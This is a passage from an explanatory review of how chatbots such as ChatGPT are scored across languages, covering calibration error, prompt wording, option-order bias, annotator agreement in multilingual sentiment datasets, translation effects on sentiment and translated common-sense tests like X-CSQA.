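The correction assumes that a chatbot either knows the answer or guesses evenly among all the options, which is rarely true. For example, one English question asks what your body may do if you don't use a towel after getting wet, and one of the options, "get melted", is easy to rule out. If ChatGPT could always rule out two of the five options, guessing would be right 33% of the time on both tasks, and the tasks would return to their original order. The data therefore don't show which task is harder.

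### Calibration and its formula

A chatbot's stated confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the chatbot is right. Of all the answers to which it gives 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. Researchers usually measure the mismatch with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

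ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a chatbot gives 20 answers.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 20 points |
| 80% | 8 | 6 | 75% | 5 points |
| 60% | 2 | 2 | 100% | 40 points |

Its ECE is (10/20 × 20) + (8/20 × 5) + (2/20 × 40) = 16 points. The maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap, is 40 points and comes from a bin with only two answers. ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so the two answers at 60%, where the chatbot was underconfident, add to the error just as overconfident answers do.

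Pelucchi and Valdenegro-Toro used 20 bins, each five percentage points wide. ChatGPT's expected calibration error (ECE) was between 10.1 (German) and 15.6 (French) for sentiment, and between 15.7 (French) and 21.8 (Italian) for common sense. The maximum errors reached 55 and 60 points, but the researchers warn that these depend heavily on bins with very few answers.

Nearly all of ChatGPT's calibration error on common sense was overconfidence. In every language, its mean confidence exceeded its accuracy by almost exactly the ECE. In Italian, for example, the difference was 21.7 points and the ECE was 21.8. ChatGPT never stated a confidence below 50% on either task, although a pure guess among five options would be right 20% of the time.

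A low ECE doesn't guarantee that stated confidence is useful. A chatbot that was right 68% of the time and gave every answer 68% confidence would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence wouldn't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers checked for this by discarding answers below a rising confidence threshold. On sentiment, the accuracy of the remaining answers did not improve as the threshold rose from 50% to 70%. On common sense, it did not improve until the threshold passed 75%. Most of the confidence range that ChatGPT used therefore carried little information about which answers were right.

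Small samples also inflate ECE. Suppose a perfectly calibrated chatbot gave 300 answers, spread evenly over six bins, and was right about 70% of the time. Chance alone would give it an ECE of about 5 points. The overconfidence here is too large to be due to chance, but the differences between languages may be mostly noise.

Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from questionable gold labels. In one question, a man could pursue his dreams again after his marriage ended, and ChatGPT had to choose what this brought him. It chose "relief" with 80% confidence, but the gold answer is "pleasure". Mistakes in the translated questions may also have lowered accuracy.

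The researchers also asked ChatGPT to explain its reasoning step by step on five items it had got wrong in each task. This corrected one sentiment answer. All five common-sense answers stayed wrong, and ChatGPT's confidence in them rose by 11 points on average. Because the sample contained only wrong answers, it can't show how often step-by-step reasoning would have changed a right answer to a wrong one.

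### The language of the prompt

Pelucchi and Valdenegro-Toro decided to translate their prompts based on a pilot with 30 tweets per language. Translating the English prompt did not change accuracy in French or Italian, but raised it from 56.7% to 66.7% in Spanish and from 56.7% to 70.0% in German. They tested only the German difference, the largest, for statistical significance (p = 0.03).

That p-value looks too low. The German accuracies correspond to 17 and 21 correct answers out of 30. The researchers used McNemar's test, which uses only the tweets that ChatGPT labelled correctly with just one of the two prompts. For a difference of four, the p-value is lowest if there are only four such tweets, all labelled correctly with the German prompt. Four coin tosses all land the same way 12.5% of the time, so the exact test can't give a p-value below 0.125. A common approximation gives 0.046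 at best.

By contrast, Lai and colleagues got better results with English prompts even when the items were in another language, according to *GPTEval*, a survey of early ChatGPT tests by Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023). Both findings could be right, because Lai and colleagues tested many languages with far less training text than German. Translated prompts are closer to how most people use a chatbot, but the score then also depends on how well the chatbot follows instructions in that language.

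### Prompt wording and answer matching

Even within one language, researchers can word the same request in many ways. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) lists earlier studies in which synonyms, paraphrases or small typos lowered accuracy. *The Wording Effect* (2026) cites work in which formatting alone changed accuracy by tens of points. It proposes reporting accuracy on the original wording, along with the worst and best accuracy across rewordings that keep the same meaning.

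Some of this sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompts each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, they first scored the open models by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. The accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. They then let the models reply in words and had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each reply matched the correct answer. Gemma 2's standard deviation fell to half a point. The four open models' rankings also became much more consistent across prompts, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

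Prompt wording still mattered on harder questions. Hua and colleagues had people check Gemma 2's replies to 50 questions from each of several tests. The verdict was the same for all 12 prompts on 86% of ARC-Challenge questions, but on only 52% of questions from GPQA, a much harder science test. So better scoring removes much of the problem, but a chatbot may still change its low-confidence answers when the prompt changes.

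Checking replies by hand shows how far off a simple program can be. Laskar and colleagues wrote scripts to find ChatGPT's answer in each reply, then had people review replies that the scripts couldn't handle.

| Test | Script alone | Script and human review |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (sentiment) | 91.9% | 92.3% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 71.7% | 72.0% |
| Winogrande (common sense) | 67.2% | 66.8% |
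| PIQA (common sense) | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| WebQuestions (open questions) | 39.6% | 50.5% |

The correction was small for most tests with a fixed set of answers and largest for open questions, where a right answer can take many forms. The exception was PIQA, whose score fell by 6.6 points after human review. Scores from a rigid script can therefore be too high as well as too low.

### The order of the options

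Some models favour certain letters in multiple-choice questions regardless of what the options say, which can affect their scores. Suppose a chatbot knows half the answers to a five-option test and picks A for the rest. If the correct answers to the rest are spread evenly over the five letters, it scores 60%. If they are all A, it scores 100%, and if none of them is, it scores 50%.

Position bias varies by model. According to *SCOPE* (2025), the ChatGPT and Llama models tended to pick the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to pick the last. The cause could be the option's position or its letter, since "A" is a far more common word in English than "D". *GYROval* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about which matters more and which way the bias runs. It also cites an experiment in which GPT-4 picked the same slot up to 91.67% of the time, and the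 experimenters could remove this bias only by averaging over all 32 versions of the prompt.

The standard check is to ask each question several times with the correct option in a different position each time. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out this method formally. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some models avoided option D when tested this way on questions about teaching. But the correct answers in the original test were spread about evenly over the four letters, and the scores from a single run were very close to the average over all four positions. An even spread can therefore keep position bias from distorting the overall score, though individual answers may still depend on the order.

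### Blocks, repeated runs and new versions

Sending items in blocks saves work but may lower the score. Laskar and colleagues gave ChatGPT factual questions one at a time and in groups of five. Its accuracy hardly changed on one set (78% and 77%) but fell from 80% to 74% on another. Pelucchi and Valdenegro-Toro used blocks three times as long and didn't run the same items singly for comparison. Their scores may therefore be somewhat lower than if they had asked one question at a time.

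A chatbot can also answer the same prompt differently each time, because it usually picks each word partly at random. In the repeated runs on 75 items, the standard deviation of accuracy was between 1.5 and 3.1 points, or about one or two answers. The individual answers may have varied more than the totals, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If ten answers changed from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right, accuracy would stay the same even though more than a quarter of the answers had changed. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) notes that randomness affects benchmark scores most when there is little data.

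Updates to the model can matter much more. Laskar and colleagues compared the 15 December 2022 version of ChatGPT with one that OpenAI released the following March, using 11 tasks designed to trip up large models. The older version scored almost 25 points higher on average when the models had to answer directly, and about three points higher when they reasoned step by step. A score for "ChatGPT" therefore means little without the date or version.

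### Test items in the training data

As in the other 2023 studies, ChatGPT may have been trained on Pelucchi and Valdenegro-Toro's test items. Any boost to its scores might be larger in English, because the original English X-CSQA questions had been public for longer than the translations. That would create a score gap between languages that didn't reflect understanding.

Rewording test questions only partly helps when a model may have seen them in training. Mao and colleagues report that critics faulted tests of whether models can work out what other people believe, because the material was already in the training data. Another team replaced some of the nouns, but Mao and colleagues doubt that this was enough, since a neural network can generalise from the original examples to close variants. Keeping the questions private is safer, but other researchers then can't check them for mistakes.

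### Stated confidence in newer models

Some newer models are much better calibrated than others. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) describes a small private multiple-choice test on which two models had better-calibrated confidence than the human tester. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated and tended to be underconfident, whereas ChatGPT in 2023 was overconfident. Larger models and those that reasoned for longer generally did better, but newer models did not always beat older ones.

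*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. This 16-point gap is about as large as ChatGPT's on English common-sense tasks in 2023, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence it needed was harder to find.

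A chatbot's confidence can be much further off on very hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved mathematical conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average estimate was 61.7%, and its observed success rate was 10.3%. Letting the model choose problems by its own estimates exaggerates the error, because it is most likely to pick those whose difficulty it has underestimated. The result doesn't show how accurate its confidence would be on tweets or everyday questions.

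Unlike these three studies, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compares languages. It tests 23 open models on 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. It also compares several ways of measuring confidence, including the percentage a model states, the probability it assigns to its chosen letter, and how often it gives the same answer in ten tries. The letter probabilities were the best calibrated and the stated percentages the worst. A chatbot's internal probabilities may therefore be a better guide to its reliability than the confidence it states to the user.

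Averaged across all methods, calibration was significantly better in English than in every other language except French. Language still made a difference after Terranova and colleagues accounted for the models' lower accuracy outside English. For stated percentages alone, though, only 10 of 84 comparisons between languages were significant, partly because those results varied widely.

*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports a much larger gap for one model. In a test of more than 100 languages, Meta's Llama 3 had an average ECE of 4.6% in English and 23.1% in the others. Those figures come from the model's internal probabilities, while Pelucchi and Valdenegro-Toro used the percentages that ChatGPT wrote in its replies. The five languages they tested all have plenty of training text, so the small differences they found don't show that calibration is similar in languages with less.

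## Scoring sentiment in many languages

Pelucchi and Valdenegro-Toro found that ChatGPT correctly identified the sentiment of 69% of the English tweets they tested and 68% of the German ones. Different people had collected the tweets in each language and labeled their sentiment. If one team was less careful or defined "neutral" differently, a chatbot that understood both languages equally well could still score lower in one.

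### How far annotators agree

Krippendorff's alpha measures how far annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For sentiment, researchers can treat negative, neutral and positive as −1, 0 and +1 and square the distance between two labels. Confusing negative with positive then counts four times as much as confusing either with neutral.

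Suppose two annotators label 100 tweets, use each label equally often and agree on 70. Two labels drawn at random would have an average squared distance of 1.33. If the annotators are one step apart on 27 tweets and two steps apart on three, the observed disagreement is (27 × 1 + 3 × 4) / 100 = 0.39, and alpha is 1 − 0.39/1.33 = 0.71. If they are two steps apart on 15 of the 30 tweets they disagree on, alpha falls to 0.44, although they still agree on 70 tweets.

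Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016), in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, studied 1.6 million tweets in 13 European languages, counting Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian as one. The 83 annotators, native speakers except for English, judged the attitude of each tweet's writer. About 15% of the tweets were judged twice, some by the same annotator and some by two different ones, so the researchers could use alpha to measure how far annotators agreed with themselves and with each other.

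| Language | Annotators | Alpha, same annotator twice | Alpha, two annotators | Same label from two annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 68% |
| Polish | 8 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 61% |
| Slovenian | 7 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 60% |
| Bulgarian | 18 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 51% |
| German | 5 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 50% |
| Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian | 13 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 50% |
| Albanian | 13 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 40% |
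| Spanish | 5 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 45% |

The other five languages (Hungarian, Portuguese, Russian, Slovak and Swedish) had one annotator each, so they have no measure of agreement between annotators. As a rule of thumb, Mozetič and colleagues suggest that alpha should exceed 0.6 when one annotator labels the same texts twice and 0.4 when different annotators label them. Only English, Polish and Slovenian meet both thresholds.

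One person labelled more than 95% of the Spanish tweets, and that person's first and second labels for the same tweets agreed with an alpha of only 0.24. The Spanish result therefore doesn't mean that sentiment is harder to judge in Spanish. A model tested on these labels would score badly however well it understood Spanish.

### Whether agreement limits a model's score

Mozetič and colleagues argue that the agreement between annotators is roughly the highest score a model can reach, because the model has no stable target when native speakers can't agree on a label. To test this, they trained classifiers on increasing numbers of tweets and scored them with alpha too. The Polish classifier stopped improving at 0.54, after 150,000 tweets, just below the annotators' 0.57. The Slovenian one peaked at 0.46, against 0.49 for the annotators. The English classifier had reached 0.52 and was still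 improving, against 0.61 for the annotators. If they are right, a score of 0.46 is nearly as good as possible on the Slovenian tweets but leaves plenty of room for improvement on the English ones.

The researchers say the argument fails when agreement is below about 0.4. The Bulgarian classifier, for example, peaked at 0.38, above the annotators' 0.37. Such low agreement usually points to a problem with the labelling and is a poor guide to how hard the task is.

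Even when the labels are good, a model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other. Suppose each annotator independently gives a tweet its most common label 80% of the time and each of the other two labels 10% of the time. Two annotators will agree on 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66% of tweets. A model that always gives the most common label will match either of them on 80%.

The low German agreement of 0.34 is largely due to two annotators, A and B, who labelled more than 90% of the tweets. B was fairly consistent, with a self-agreement of 0.76, but A reached only 0.59, and the two often disagreed with each other. When the researchers trained a classifier on everyone's labels, its score soon began to fall as they added tweets. When they used only A's labels, the score peaked at 30,000 tweets, and with only B's it was still improving when the tweets ran out.

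Serbian and Croatian are so similar that the researchers found them hard to tell apart in tweets, yet the Croatian classifier reached 0.59 and the Serbian one only about 0.33. Much of the gap probably comes from the labels, since a single, consistent annotator labelled all the Croatian tweets, whereas 11 people who often disagreed labelled the Serbian ones. The higher score isn't necessarily more meaningful, because the Croatian classifier only had to predict one person's judgements.

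### Eight datasets in one benchmark

Pelucchi and Valdenegro-Toro took their tweets from the Unified Multilingual Sentiment Analysis Benchmark (UMSAB), which has one dataset for each of eight languages. Barbieri, Espinosa Anke and Camacho-Collados built the benchmark for their paper *XLM-T* (2021) by cutting every dataset to 3,033 tweets, the size of the smallest, and balancing the three labels. Balancing stops a model from gaining an advantage in one language because "neutral" is common there, but many other differences remain.

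Seven projects made the datasets, each with its own annotators. Only the Arabic and English tweets come from the same project, which collected both with the same keywords. The Arabic tweets include trending topics such as the iPhone and vegetarianism, while comments on television shows dominate the Portuguese ones. The "Hindi" tweets include some in Bengali and Tamil, and the Spanish ones come from Spain, Peru and Costa Rica.

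Barbieri and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R on each of eight languages in turn and tested it on all eight. The table gives the model's macro F1 on each language after training on that language and after training on English.

| Test language | When people posted the test tweets | Trained on the same language | Trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Dec. 2016–Jan. 2017 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Arabic | Dec. 2016–Jan. 2017 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
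| French | 2014–2016 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| German | Aug.–Oct. 2013 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Italian | 2016 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Spanish | July 2016–Jan. 2017 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Portuguese | Jan.–July 2017 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| "Hindi" | Three months, dates unknown | 0.37 | 0.53 |

The English-trained model did as well on Arabic as the Arabic-trained one, even though Arabic has a different script and belongs to another language family. On French, which is closer to English, it scored 20 points below the French-trained model. Barbieri and colleagues suggest that shared topics matter as well as the relationship between the languages. The French tweets came from a competition on opinion and figurative language, so they may also contain more irony than the others. French was ChatGPT's worst language for sentiment, and this choice of tweets could explain that at least as well as any weakness in French.

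The date of a tweet can also affect how accurately a system scores it. In the 13-language study, the Portuguese classifier's score dropped sharply after the government approved new austerity measures in November 2013 and many people posted angry tweets. The classifier needed another 100,000 labelled tweets to recover. A chatbot with broad knowledge would probably do better than that classifier, which had learned only from its training tweets, but it may still misread a tweet about a forgotten local scandal.

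In UMSAB, topic, period and labelling rules therefore change along with the language. More tweets from the same sources would make each score more precise but would not show which of these differences caused a gap in scores.

### Mixed feelings and missing tone marks

How often annotators agree can depend as much on which labels they are offered as on who they are. In *NaijaSenti* (Muhammad, Adelani and colleagues, 2022), three native speakers per language labelled about 30,000 tweets in each of Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Besides positive, negative and neutral, they could choose "mixed", for a tweet such as "I love an IPhone 10, but its camera is bad", or "indeterminate", for a tweet whose sentiment they could only guess.

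The annotators seldom agreed on which tweets were mixed. Agreement on that label, measured by Fleiss' kappa, which also corrects for chance, was 0.30 in Hausa, 0.24 in Yoruba, 0.13 in Pidgin and 0.02 in Igbo. Some annotators saw mixed tweets as simply positive or negative. The final data contain 1,696 mixed tweets in Pidgin and only 19 in Igbo. Igbo speakers are unlikely to have mixed feelings that rarely, so the Igbo annotators were probably using the label differently.

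Muhammad and colleagues then reduced the data to three labels, and overall kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.61 in Hausa and from 0.35 to 0.46 in Pidgin. Part of this rise comes from how they processed the labels. When two annotators chose "positive" and the third chose "mixed", the researchers changed the third label to "positive" before calculating agreement. They also dropped tweets that didn't have at least two positive, negative or neutral labels. The remaining tweets are easier to label than the original set, and the number dropped differs by language.

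A second panel of three annotators relabelled 200 tweets, and its majority label matched the first panel's official label for 75% of tweets in Hausa, 76% in Igbo, 78% in Pidgin and 85% in Yoruba. After fine-tuning, AfriBERTa, a small model trained on African languages, had a weighted F1 of 0.81 in both Hausa and Igbo. Agreement and F1 are different measures, so the comparison is rough, but the model may have learned the first panel's labelling habits well enough to predict its labels better than a second panel of native speakers could.

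Many Twitter users leave out the marks above and below letters that show tone and pronunciation in Yoruba, which makes some tweets ambiguous. Without the marks, "Awon omo fo abo" can mean that the children washed the dishes or broke them. In Igbo, a missing tone mark and question mark can make "Will you ever be able to talk sensibly?" look the same as a compliment on someone's maturity. Readers on Twitter can often work out the meaning from the conversation, but an annotator or chatbot that sees only one tweet has to guess. Hausa doesn't have this problem, and its annotators labelled eight tweets indeterminate, compared with 1,909 in Igbo.

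Many people also mix languages within a tweet. About 43% of the Igbo tweets also contain English, compared with 23% of the Hausa tweets and 19% of the Yoruba tweets. An Igbo score therefore partly measures how well a chatbot handles English, and the chatbot might do worse with someone who writes only Igbo.

### What translation does to sentiment

A parallel test set, in which the items are translations of one another, would remove the differences in topic and period, but the comparison is fair only if translation preserves sentiment. *How Translation Alters Sentiment* (Mohammad, Salameh and Kiritchenko, 2015) tested this on 1,199 social media posts in Levantine Arabic, the dialects spoken in Syria and nearby countries. A human translator and a machine each translated the posts into English, and people and sentiment programs then labelled each translation. The table shows how often these labels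 matched those that Arabic speakers gave the original posts.

| Version of the post | Labels from people | Labels from a program |
|---|---|---|
| Original Arabic | 73.8% (agreement between annotators) | 65.3% |
| Human translation | 71.3% | 67.7% |
| Machine translation | 57.2% | 62.1% |

Human translation added little to the usual disagreement between annotators. English readers often misjudged the sentiment of machine-translated text, while the program was less affected. The same was true of 2,000 tweets from Syria, where the program matched the Arabic labels 79% of the time and English readers matched them 71% of the time. The program had trained on other posts from the same collection, so it may have learned which mistranslations tended to go with which sentiment.

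Mohammad and colleagues wanted to find out why labels changed in translation, so they gave a bilingual judge 100 posts whose label had changed in human translation and 100 in machine translation. The judge, who could give more than one reason per post, blamed cultural differences for 73 of the changes in human translation and bad translation for 41. For machine translation, the judge blamed bad translation for 95 and cultural differences for 10. In 58 of the machine translations, the words that carried the sentiment had disappeared or become neutral. These proportions don't apply to translations in general, because the researchers picked posts on which Arabic speakers had agreed strongly and the English program had been right.

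The cultural cases are the most troublesome for a parallel test because a better translator can't always fix them. One post said roughly "honestly... I have no comment". English readers labelled it neutral, but Arabic speakers often say this when they are too disgusted to go on. Another said that "the good is still coming", a common sarcastic warning that worse is on the way. If a test's makers copied the Arabic labels to the English versions, they would mark an English reader wrong for a sensible answer, but if they relabelled the English, the two versions would no longer test the same thing.

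Machine translation has improved greatly since 2015, but *Is it Great or Terrible?* (2020) still found that online tools could lose or reverse the sentiment of Arabic reviews. Comstock, Sharma and Belov (2025) report in *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation* that both human and machine translators move a text's emotional vocabulary towards what is usual in the target language. Machine translators, unlike human ones, also narrow the text's range of meanings, especially for words about knowledge and certainty. A translation can therefore have the right polarity but be blander than the original.

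Blander text can be easier to score. *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts* (2025) found that sentiment models, even one built for Danish, did better on Danish literary sentences after Google Translate had turned them into English. The paper suggests that the translations modernised the language, making it more like the tweets in the models' training data. Testing a chatbot on these translations would probably overestimate how well it understands Danish literature.

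Polarity is also a poor measure of whether translation preserves the particular emotion. In *Beyond Semantics*, Wiśniewski and Czudy (2026) have three small language models translate Reddit comments from GoEmotions into German, French, Spanish, Italian or Polish and back into English. A classifier then checks whether the original emotion is still present. Comparing English with English requires no annotators in the other five languages, but it can't show which of the two translations changed the emotion.

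### Dialects and formal language

Even within one language, a score depends on which variety people wrote in. Arabic speakers learn Modern Standard Arabic as a common written form, but on social media they often use their own dialect, which has no strict spelling rules and may express negation differently. Mohammad and colleagues gave their Arabic program lists of words that tend to be positive or negative. On the Levantine posts, the program was right 62.0% of the time without a list, and 62.4% and 63.0% with two general Arabic lists. A list built from dialect words raised this to 65.3%, although it was the smallest of the three. The dialect list made no difference on the Syrian tweets, perhaps because they used a less varied vocabulary and the program could learn enough from the tweets themselves.

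Bengali has a colloquial written form and an older, formal one with many words from Sanskrit. In *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment*, Lia and Roy Dipta (2026) ran four sentiment classifiers on 7,350 Bengali sentences and their English translations. They converted each prediction to a score from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). They counted an inversion when a sentence scored above 0.1 in one language and below −0.1 in the other.

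| Classifier | Inversions | Average gap between languages, colloquial Bengali | Average gap between languages, formal Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-T (XLM-R with further training on tweets) | 3.6% | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Tabularis (compressed, then trained on synthetic data) | 8.6% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| IndicBERT (built for Indian languages) | 20.0% | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| mDistilBERT (compressed) | 28.7% | 0.38 | 0.46 |

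mDistilBERT scored "This is a complete disaster and I hate it" at −0.98 in English and +0.53 in Bengali. An ordinary accuracy score would count this as one mistake, the same as calling the sentence neutral. A chatbot that made this mistake might congratulate a user who was complaining.

All four classifiers were less consistent on formal Bengali, where IndicBERT's average gap was 57% larger. Lia and Roy Dipta attribute this to training data that is mostly recent web text. People who write formally, as in academic or administrative work, would then get less reliable results than people who write casually.

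The study has no human sentiment labels, so it measures only whether a classifier is consistent between languages. If the translation is faithful, an inversion means at least one of the two predictions is wrong, but it does not show which one. A classifier could also avoid inversions by labeling every text neutral. The inversion rates also do not apply to chatbots, which are much larger than these classifiers.

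Lia and Roy Dipta also propose an overall measure of stability:

stability = (1 − average gap / 2) × (1 − inversion rate)

On this measure, XLM-T scores 0.83 and Tabularis 0.82, although Tabularis inverts the sentiment more than twice as often. Its smaller average gap makes up for the inversions. The inversion rate itself is more useful where an inverted label would do real harm.

### Emotion in about 30 languages

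Muhammad and colleagues planned to extend NaijaSenti to other African languages under the name AfriSenti. More recent work has moved from polarity to emotions and expanded beyond Africa. *Brighter* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) presents emotion datasets in 28 languages. Most of the texts are in low-resource languages from Africa, Asia, Eastern Europe and Latin America. Fluent speakers labelled the texts and could assign several emotions to each one.

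A related competition covered more than 30 languages from seven families, according to UNED's *SemEval-2025 Task 11*. Teams had to predict which of six emotions a text expressed and, in 11 languages, how strong each one was. In a third track, they had to apply what a model had learned in some languages to another. The competition drew over 700 participants and nearly 100 papers describing their systems, according to GippLab, a Göttingen research group that took part in the project.

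With this much data, researchers no longer have to judge multilingual ability from a few European languages. But *BRIGHTER* (2025) reports that performance varied with the kind of text as well as the language, so ranking languages by their scores would have much the same problem as a ranking based on UMSAB.

Large models can still score much lower on sentiment in some languages than in others. Lia and Roy Dipta cite a 2025 paper by Chen, Shang and Wang in which GPT-4 had an F1 of about 84% in English and 67% in low-resource languages. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the more recent tests of GPT-6 Luna by Piccolo and colleagues covered five languages, too few to show whether this gap has closed.

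### Keeping every annotator's label

Most benchmarks keep a single gold label per item, which discards disagreement among annotators. Suppose six of ten people label a tweet negative and four label it neutral. Under a majority vote, a chatbot that answers "neutral" scores zero. A scorer that keeps all ten labels can give 0.6 points for "negative" and 0.4 for "neutral".

This also gives each language its own maximum score, which a chatbot reaches by always choosing the most popular label. If that label gets an average of 90% of the votes in one language and 70% in another, a chatbot that scores 63% in both has reached 70% of the maximum in the first and 90% in the second. Scoring by majority vote would hide this difference.

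Muhammad and colleagues mention using annotators' disagreements as an option for future work. In NaijaSenti, they discarded tweets on which all three annotators disagreed and had an independent person settle two-to-one splits between "positive" and "negative". Three labels per tweet would show only roughly how opinion divides. Ten would be better, but finding ten reliable annotators is expensive, particularly for languages in which researchers struggled to recruit two.

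Keeping every label also keeps the careless ones. The main Spanish annotator in the 13-language study often gave the same tweet different labels. Those labels shouldn't be treated as a range of legitimate opinions and are worth replacing. Having annotators label some items twice helps to distinguish carelessness from real disagreement. The Bulgarian annotators agreed well with themselves (0.72) but poorly with each other (0.37), so they probably read the tweets, or the instructions, in different but stable ways. Their disagreement is worth keeping, or at least investigating.

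### Language models as judges of sentiment

A language model can label texts cheaply, and using the same model for every language removes differences between teams of annotators. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to judge the sentiment of machine-written texts in 11 languages. To check the model's labels in two of these languages, one person labelled 150 texts in each without seeing the model's answers. Each set of 150 contained 50 texts that GPT-4.1 had labelled negative, 50 positive and 50 neutral.

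| GPT-4.1's label | Person agreed, English | Person agreed, Javanese |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 47 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Positive | 50 of 50 | 36 of 50 |
| Neutral | 48 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| All labels | 96.7% | 78.0% |

GPT-4.1's mistakes as a judge of Javanese weren't evenly spread. Of the 62 texts the native speaker called negative, it had labelled 16 positive or neutral. If that pattern held more widely, a chatbot that produced gloomy or hostile Javanese would look friendlier than it was.

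Laurent and colleagues consider the judge highly reliable for the direction of sentiment, but their evidence is thin. Only one person checked each language, so there is no way to tell how often two Javanese speakers would have agreed, and some of the 22% may be ordinary human disagreement. One of the researchers checked the English. The texts came from small models that the researchers had pushed towards positive or negative language, which probably made the English ones easier to label than tweets. The researchers acknowledge that such judges may have English-centred biases and miss nuances in languages like Javanese.

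The language of the judge's instructions matters too. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, 2026) tested models that rate the general quality of answers in English, Spanish and Basque. The ratings were closer to the reference scores when the scoring instructions stayed in English than when the researchers translated them. The same may be true for sentiment, but the paper didn't test that. English instructions could also encourage a judge to apply English ideas of what sounds positive.

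Using one model to label every language makes the labels more consistent but not more correct. If the model mislabels the Arabic "I have no comment" as neutral, it will do so every time, and a chatbot that makes the same mistake will be scored as correct. Language models are safer as a second opinion, for example to flag gold labels for people to recheck. If a model's labels are to replace human ones, at least two native speakers should first label a sample in every language, so that researchers can check whether the model disagrees with the speakers more than they disagree with each other.

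## Scoring common sense in many languages

Translating a common-sense test can make a question unanswerable. *mCSQA* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2024) gives the example "How do we make a cake?", with the options "roast", "broil", "grill", "toast" and "bake". An English speaker will pick "bake", but all five options translate into Japanese as the same verb, *yaku*.

Multilingual sentiment tests use different tweets in each language, which makes the scores hard to compare. Most multilingual common-sense tests avoid that problem by using the same questions, translated from English. But translation can leave a question without a correct answer, and even when it doesn't, the question still describes everyday life in an English-speaking country. Researchers can avoid both problems by writing new questions in each language, but then they can't compare the scores directly.

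### Machine translation

In *Common Sense Beyond English*, Lin, Lee and colleagues (2021) made X-CSQA by translating CommonsenseQA into 15 languages. They used DeepL for ten of them and Google's service for Arabic, Hindi, Swahili, Urdu and Vietnamese. Human translation would have cost around $10,000, and they expected software to translate the questions adequately because they are mostly short and simple.

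To check the translations, Lin and colleagues used software to translate each question back into English and compared the result with the original. They used a small language model to turn both versions into vectors, then calculated the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. This is more forgiving than counting matching words. If the original is "I have a book", then "I have a novel" scores higher than "I have a tool". They dropped questions that scored below 0.85, a threshold they chose by reading through the Chinese versions.

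The check catches garbled sentences but can miss distinctions lost in translation. If a program translated both "roast" and "bake" as *yaku*, and *yaku* back as "bake", nearly all of the English would still match. The cake question could then pass the check even though no Japanese reader could answer it.

Lin and colleagues also tried to remove questions whose answers depend on culture, such as what people usually drink in the morning or when a wedding usually starts. They dropped test questions that contained keywords about social behaviour or that a sentiment classifier didn't rate as neutral. They inspected the rest by hand only in English and Chinese, and acknowledge that they didn't systematically measure how well the filter worked for the other languages. The filter makes the test fairer but also narrower, because social conventions are part of common sense.

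Native speakers later found mistakes in the translations. Pelucchi and Valdenegro-Toro say these make some questions and answers unclear and may have lowered ChatGPT's scores outside English. They don't say how many questions and answers are affected, so the mistakes could explain much or little of ChatGPT's five to nine point lead in English.

Translation quality may also vary between languages. When Lin and colleagues trained XLM-R on the English questions and tested it on the translations, its accuracy averaged 56% over the ten languages translated with DeepL and 47% over the five translated with Google. The Google group includes Swahili and Urdu, the two languages with the least training text, which may account for much of the gap, but poor translations would also lower the scores. Lin and colleagues argue from a related set of translated sentences that translation quality wasn't an important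 factor, since every model did better in Chinese than in Vietnamese although the Chinese translations had a lower similarity score (0.879 against 0.882). That difference is too small to support the argument.

They say their goal was to compare models rather than languages, and X-CSQA is much better suited to that, because two models tested in Urdu face the same mistakes in the questions, while a model tested in Urdu and German faces different mistakes in each language.

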